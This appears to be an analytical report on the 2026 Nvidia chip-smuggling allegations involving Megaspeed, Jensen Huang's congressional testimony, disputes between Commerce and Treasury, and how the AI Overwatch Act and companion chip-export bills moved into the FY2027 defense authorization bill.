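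Prosecutors describe a scheme with several parts, some of them reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026):

1. Shao paid for servers containing Nvidia chips.
2. He used companies he owned to hide the fact that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.
3. He coordinated the shipment of the servers to China.
4. After servers had left, the conspirators used fake replicas to get through US inspections.

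Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in charge of the case, said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. If they prove this, the case would support Mast's warnings about the military much better than his examples of Alibaba and Tencent, which mostly serve civilians.

These are still allegations, and Liaw is awaiting trial. Prosecutors charged three people but not Megaspeed, which had denied wrongdoing before the new charges. They did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. The "billions of dollars" in the March announcement refers to the scheme as prosecutors described it then, not to the amount Megaspeed received. Nobody disputes that Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed, that the US government was investigating the company, and that Nvidia then stopped selling to it.

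### What Huang told Congress

Mast's committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

For years, Huang assured people that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He would not repeat this to the House committees, but members gave different accounts of his new position. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), reports that he had seen accounts of smuggling and did not deny them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

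Huang was clearer in his answer to the Senate. He told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He did not say that Nvidia had smuggled anything, and in that sentence he did not identify the smugglers or say how many chips they had moved.

Huang also became more careful about Megaspeed over those two days. In his prepared statement for the House, quoted in *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), he made a qualified denial, stating that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." By Thursday, he described only his past belief, telling senators that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that recent media reports had raised more questions (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

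According to the House committees' Republican members, Jensen Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company, or why Nvidia stopped selling to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know," or about one every two and a half minutes. The count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the committees also asked about his private life and about details a chief executive might leave to others. But Megaspeed had been in the news for weeks, and he must have expected questions about it.

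Huang was more forthcoming in the Senate. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

Congress is also examining whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive, poses a security risk. Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he never gave her sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

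### Mast's charge and Nvidia's defense

After the House interview, Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness," a legal term for deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact. He first made the charge conditional, telling reporters that if Huang had truthfully said he did not know, then he was willfully blind to the connection between Nvidia's chips, military uses and national security. Three days later, Mast and John Moolenaar repeated the charge without the condition in a joint statement. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told Huang she did not know whether the problem was willful blindness or "just plain incompetence."

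Her doubt is reasonable, because a poor memory doesn't show that someone avoided learning the facts. Mast would have better evidence if he looked at the months before June 2025. Nvidia knew the government was investigating Megaspeed, and at some point it also knew that Megaspeed was reluctant to let it inspect some of the chips. If Nvidia kept shipping after that without finding out why, the charge would be strong. If it stopped within days, its checks would appear to have worked, although slowly. Congress would therefore learn more from the dates of Megaspeed's refusal and Nvidia's last shipments than from questioning Huang further about what he remembers.

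Huang's 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion is harder to defend. He knew that American officials were investigating a large customer for diversion, and listeners would not have guessed that from what he said. He may have meant that he had seen no proof, since an investigation does not prove diversion.

Nvidia says it followed the law and acted before it had to. Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) that, according to the company, Megaspeed was not on the entity list or the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a seller that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia's block on Megaspeed was voluntary, as the company says, but not entirely spontaneous. A government timeline shows that Commerce investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records only a month earlier.

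Huang also told senators that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This assurance does little to rebut a charge of willful blindness, because it covers only what Nvidia believed, and a company that asked few questions could honestly say the same.

His better argument is that chips pass through many companies before they reach the user. Oreskovic reports that Huang said diversion probably came from his "customer's customer's customer." The December charges fit this description. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, a front company orders the servers, and Megaspeed's name does not have to appear on either order. Nvidia's no-sell list would not catch such a sale unless the server maker found out who was behind the front company.

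Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Huang told the senators he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling." He meant this as a call for partnership with the government, but it also supports Mast's argument that the country can't rely on companies to police their own sales. Scott raised much the same issue at the hearing when he asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

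### Treasury against Commerce

If Nvidia is right that nobody formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department shares some of the blame. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already publicly accused Lutnick, on November 13, of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China, according to Schifrin (2026), in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*. Bessent complained that Commerce should have blacklisted Megaspeed sooner.

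Members of both parties then pressed the Commerce Department too. Meeks asked why the administration had not shared its security concerns with Nvidia, vetted H200 license applications carefully or written new rules against smuggling. Scott ordered Lutnick to preserve his department's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Scott's committee authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

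Lutnick can't be responsible for all of the delay, because the investigation had begun by 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Commerce may also have had a good reason to stay silent. Investigators sometimes let a suspect carry on to find out who else is involved, and a formal letter to Nvidia could have warned Megaspeed. The letters and internal records Scott wants should show whether anyone at Commerce deliberately held back or the department just failed to act.

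Either way, this is a problem for Huang's view that one enforcer is enough. Part of Nvidia's defense is that Commerce never told it to stop. The more convincing that defense is, the stronger the case for having someone outside the department ask what it knows about a buyer.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Commerce made its first policy response to the scandal on November 16, when it released an interim final rule (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Such a rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments, and this one took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

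The rule deals with remote use of chips, which doesn't require smuggling. A Chinese developer can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet. Scott said there were reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The January rule required information about remote users only when the chips were going to China or Macau, so it didn't cover these customers.

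Data center operators still have to know who their customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in another country, much as Shao allegedly ordered servers through his own companies. The November rule makes it riskier for operators not to ask, but it doesn't let officials see directly what is running on the machines.

Both sides can cite the rule. Opponents of the act can point out that Commerce closed a gap without Congress, and within days of Huang's resignation, much faster than Congress usually passes a law. Supporters can point out that Commerce acted only after a public scandal, and that a later secretary could reverse the rule as easily as Lutnick issued it.

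### Whether chips can report where they are

David Sacks had argued that exported chips were easy to check on because server racks are large and heavy. The alleged use of replica servers seriously weakens this argument, because someone who only counts racks can't tell a working server from a convincing replica.

A chip that could prove its own location would be much harder to fake. One method relies on the speed of light:

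1. The maker stores a secret digital key inside each chip.
2. A trusted computer nearby, in Singapore for example, sends the chip a random number over the internet.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The trusted computer checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from Singapore. Mainland China is much farther away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. A replica server without the key could not answer.

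With this method, ordinary network delays can make a chip look too far away even when it is where it should be. A chip that is switched off or still in its packaging cannot respond, and someone with enough skill and time might extract the key. The method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would not help with a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia or a military laboratory that rents them in Shanghai.

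Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Its usefulness depends on whether customers can turn it off and on what Nvidia does when a group of chips stops reporting. A chip may stop reporting for an innocent reason, but if thousands of a buyer's chips do, that buyer should not get another shipment until someone has checked on them in person.

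Better tracking would also weaken Huang's defense. Nvidia can reasonably say today that it loses track of a chip after the second or third sale, but it would have less excuse if its own software could locate the chip.

### What Mast's bill would catch

Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would review a sale only after someone applied for a license. Smugglers do not apply, so Congress would not review their sales. The table shows how this limit applies to the main ways a barred user might get computing power.

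| How the user gets it | Main US safeguard | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed buyer in China lets the military use its chips | Certifications under the January rule | Stricter certifications and notice to Congress before the sale |
| A buyer outside China secretly sends chips there | Sellers' checks, inspections and prosecutions | No review, because nobody applies for a license to China |
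| A Chinese company rents chips in a third country | The November rule | Security standards, but only for American cloud companies that want "trusted" status |

Megaspeed belongs in the second row, if the allegations are true. Mast's bill would not by itself have stopped the servers prosecutors describe. Its relaxed rules for trusted American cloud companies might help a little, because vetted owners would hold more of the chips outside the United States. But smuggling might increase if the bill cut off licensed H200 sales and Chinese buyers turned to the black market.

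The case does support Mast's more general claim that someone should check what companies and Commerce report. Nvidia's chief executive gave Congress a different account of diversion under oath in 2026 than he had given the public in 2025. But Congress questioned him using powers it already had. It can question executives and demand records without the AI Overwatch Act, though it usually does so only after something has gone wrong.

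Under the bill, some of those questions would come up before the chips leave, at least for licensed sales. The most useful part might be the alternative assessment from the director of national intelligence. Oreskovic notes that US intelligence sources have told The New York Times that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. If intelligence officials knew something similar about a company applying for H200s, the director could tell Congress directly, even if Commerce wanted to approve the sale. Without that assessment, the committees would depend largely on Commerce's account of the buyer.

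Prosecutors in the Megaspeed case allege that the defendants evaded the licensing system altogether, so the case is not evidence that licensed buyers of the H200 have broken their promises. To find out whether they have, BIS would have to inspect the Chinese data centers that received the roughly 100,000 H200s, check who had used the chips, and publish at least a summary. If BIS could not get in, or could not identify the users, Egan and Sanders would be right about the certifications, and Congress would be reviewing claims that nobody could check.

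## From the committee vote to the defense bill

On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with Darrell Issa voting "present." A vote in the full House would normally have come next. Axios reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not committed either way.

The House does not appear to have voted on the bill by itself. Supporters attached it to the annual defense bill (NDAA), and a senior House Republican released the final text of the defense bill on December 8. As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on the final text.

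### Why the bill needed another bill to carry it

In June, five months after the committee vote, Mast offered his text as an amendment to the House's defense bill. He would have had little reason to do so if the House had already passed his bill. A month later, a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office still described Mast's bill as advanced by the Foreign Affairs Committee. The nearly 400 House members outside the committee therefore never had to take a public position on it.

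That may have suited Republican leaders. A floor vote would have made their members choose between a committee chairman and a White House adviser, soon after influencers had told Trump's supporters that the bill was an attack on him. Passage by a margin close to the committee's would also have embarrassed the administration.

The defense bill offered a way around this. On its own, the AI Overwatch Act would have needed floor time in both houses, probably 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of a president whose power it limits. As part of the defense bill, it mainly needed the agreement of party leaders and the chairs of the committees responsible for export controls. Members would then vote on the whole package, and Trump would have to sign or veto all of it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell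 Chip Sales to China*).

The disadvantage is that lawmakers settle much of the wording in private, where one powerful opponent can get a measure removed. Supporters of chip limits lost the GAIN AI Act that way in December 2025.

### Sacks's departure and the Senate bill

Sacks, Mast's best-known opponent in the government, stopped serving as AI and crypto czar on March 26. He moved to the president's council of science and technology advisers, which makes recommendations but does not run export policy. The administration kept approving H200 sales after his move.

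In April, Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who had worked together on the GAIN AI Act, introduced the Senate version of the bill. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, so the bill had influential sponsors in both parties.

Warren soon began asking what Nvidia was doing to stop it. Huang declined to testify at the committee's public hearing on AI on June 11, but he attended a private dinner with Republican senators. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren said he could not find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public," and asked whether he had been lobbying senators to kill bipartisan chip bills. She did not say that he had, but she had reason to ask, because Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act the year before.

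### A place in a stalled defense bill

On July 14, Banks announced that he had secured the AI Overwatch Act's place in the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). According to a news item on his website the next day, however, the act would be in the "manager's amendment" along with two other chip bills, and much was "still in flux." A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together and offer on the floor. The act would therefore become part of the defense bill only if the Senate took up the bill and adopted the package.

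Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) presented the act as the latest step in a policy that Trump already supported. The office said in its announcement that the administration had put the core principles of the GAIN AI Act into its H200 rule, and that the AI Overwatch Act would now codify the rule's controls. The first claim is only partly true, because the rule protects American orders but doesn't require exporters to offer every chip to American customers first. The second claim repeated what Mast's committee had said in January and was incomplete for the same reasons.

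Democrats blocked the Senate bill that same week because they objected to Trump's war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Several of the strongest supporters of the chip limits were Democrats, so their own party was holding up the bill that was supposed to include the limits.

The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted no, again because of the war. The House had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification rules for voters, before sending the defense bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they did not have the votes for that act, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent it to him.

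In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the House with the one approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee, presumably because the full Senate had not yet passed its version.

The delay also gave opponents more time. In late September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The report comes from a small news site, so it is weaker evidence than an account from a major outlet or a lobbying disclosure, but it is plausible because both companies make chips that the January rule allows into China. Beijing had also objected in July, calling the proposed limits a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as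 threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Scott's approval and the Nvidia scandal

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the defense bill, and only Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, still had to approve them, Faisal reports. Scott approved them on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified. Exactly a year earlier, lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defense bill.

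The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) gives the hearing much of the credit for the bills' progress. By the newspaper's own account, however, Scott had approved them before the hearing started. Huang's answers may have won over other members, but they cannot explain Scott's approval, which removed the last important obstacle.

The wider scandal over Huang and the smuggling of Nvidia chips, which had been in the news since November, is a better explanation. All three bills had been candidates for the Senate's package since July, so the scandal did not put them on the agenda. But the GAIN AI Act had got further by this point in 2025, when it had passed the full Senate, and Nvidia and the White House still stopped it. The scandal probably helped most by making it harder for anyone to block a bill on Nvidia's behalf again.

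Scott's opening statement, in the transcript Hendrix published, suggests how much the mood had changed. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said. He also called national security a rare subject on which the two parties were "of one mind." Warren agreed about the danger, but she blamed the administration as well as Huang, asking why the government had let him put profits ahead of national security.

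### How far Huang's position moved

At the hearing, Huang said he supported tighter laws. Banks replied by bringing up Nvidia's earlier lobbying. Banks had good reason to be skeptical, because Huang's support came only after congressional leaders had agreed on the new limits.

When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, pressed Huang on sales to China, he still argued that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it, Mollman and Feldman report. Britt called this "totally unacceptable."

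In 2025, Huang had wanted to sell China the most competitive chips possible. By defending only the sale of older chips, he moved much closer to what Sacks had argued for. That position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell, but not with canceling licenses for the H200, an older chip.

Nvidia might have a commercial reason to welcome the chip-tracking part of the new legislation. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, the company's technology for locating its chips. If Nvidia alone insisted on tracking, a reluctant buyer could turn to AMD. A law that required tracking from every American chipmaker would remove that disadvantage, though buyers could still turn to Huawei.

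### Where the administration stands

The White House has said much more about keeping the best chips from China than about who should decide whether to sell it less advanced ones. After the hearing, spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced American chips to go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies." In the remarks Mollman and Feldman quote, he neither supported nor opposed the AI Overwatch Act. His position is consistent with the Blackwell ban but leaves unclear whether Trump would accept congressional review of H200 sales.

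In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the view that older chips needed no further limits, but he also accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep the newest ones from China. Bessent's complaint was therefore about enforcement, and he could support measures against smuggling while still opposing a bill that made the H200 harder to sell.

China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about how to handle exports of advanced chips. On November 19, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to have both men questioned together with Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Scott said he would be happy to arrange it.

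Lutnick agreed under some pressure to attend the public hearing on December 17. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said at the December 3 hearing that Lutnick had recently indicated he would not come. Tillis said this had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions," meaning senators were delaying votes on nominees to Lutnick's department. Lutnick wrote on X the same day that he would attend, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. By December 17, the House and perhaps the Senate may already have voted on the limits his department would have to enforce.

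Trump has supported Huang. Huang told senators that the president called him twice during his short absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the company's board about his return. But helping Huang keep his job is different from protecting Nvidia's sales. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) mentions no White House effort like the one against the GAIN AI Act in its account of the December bill.

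### What the December text contains

The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Its opening section divides the bill into nine parts, some of which have little to do with defense, such as Division G on water projects and Division H, the Fix Our Forests Act. None of the nine titles mentions the AI Overwatch Act. The Act would fit naturally in Division I, "Other Matters," but that title doesn't show what the division contains.

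The contents list also includes a section on a "joint explanatory statement," which negotiators from the two houses normally write to explain a compromise. Its inclusion supports Faisal's report of an agreement between House and Senate leaders, and means the December text is more than the House's opening offer.

News reports are more specific about the chip measures. The Business Times says the bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld describe three chip measures, including one that gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Some of their details come from Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who opposes selling any AI chips to China.

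The table compares what Mast proposed for the House bill in June with the Senate version in July and the December compromise:

| Version | Blackwell ban | Review by Congress | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast's House amendment, June | No expiry date; Commerce could not loosen the limits until two years after submitting its AI strategy | Notice 30 days before a license, or 60 in summer | Security standards for American cloud companies seeking "trusted" status |
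| Senate version, July | 18 months | Notice to Congress in the April bill; July waiting period unclear | Unclear |
| Final House text, December | At least 18 months | Congress gets power over advanced chip exports; waiting period unclear | Commerce must require licenses |

The shorter ban could matter a good deal to Trump. If he signed the bill on December 20, 2026, and the period started that day, eighteen months would end on June 20, 2028, leaving his administration seven months in which it might allow Blackwell sales. A two-year period would leave only one month. Both periods would end later if they started with the AI strategy, as in Mast's June text.

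It is also unclear what would happen after the 18 months. McGuire described a ban "for the next 18 months," which suggests it would then expire. The Business Times wrote "at least 18 months," which is closer to Mast's June text. If the final bill works the same way, the ban would stay in place without any action by the president.

It is unclear from either description how much the bill would affect the H200. Shepardson and Freifeld do not say whether the negotiators kept the June text's cancellation of existing licenses and its freeze on new ones. The final bill would be much closer to what Bessent wanted without those provisions, but would undo sales that Trump personally approved if they remain.

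The provision on remote access goes further than anything in Mast's June text. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department would have to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The department had already acted against one form of remote access in November, with its rule on data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies. A requirement in law would prevent a later commerce secretary from simply dropping such controls, though the details would still depend on the department's regulations.

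### What the two companion bills add

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, which license review cannot catch. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December text includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. Tracking could help the government discover that a chip sold in Singapore had ended up in Shanghai.

The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Business Times names ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, as one of the companies the bill is meant to affect. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said it would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China.

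McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but it would still require a ban on the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now export to China. The ban would give Washington some influence over foreign manufacturers, which may need American parts or software to build their machines. The measure also bears on Sacks's worry that chip bans help Huawei, because Huawei needs well-equipped factories to meet any extra demand.

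### The votes still needed

Shepardson and Freifeld reported on December 8 that the House could vote on the bill that week. It would then need to pass the Senate before going to Trump. The House also planned a separate vote on December 9 on another part of the package, a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. The reporters mentioned no separate vote on the chip measures.

A large majority for the defense bill would be weak evidence of support for congressional review of chip sales. The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and also contains aviation safety rules that lawmakers drafted after a deadly crash. A member who dislikes the AI Overwatch Act could still vote for the bill for other reasons. In July, Democrats who wanted chip limits voted against a defense bill because of Iran.

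Trump's signature would also not necessarily mean that he agrees with the chip limits, since he could stop them only by vetoing the entire defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days. He might sign this one to avoid another override.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. If the defense bill failed, supporters would have to reintroduce the AI Overwatch Act in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and Mast would no longer chair a committee where he could start it.
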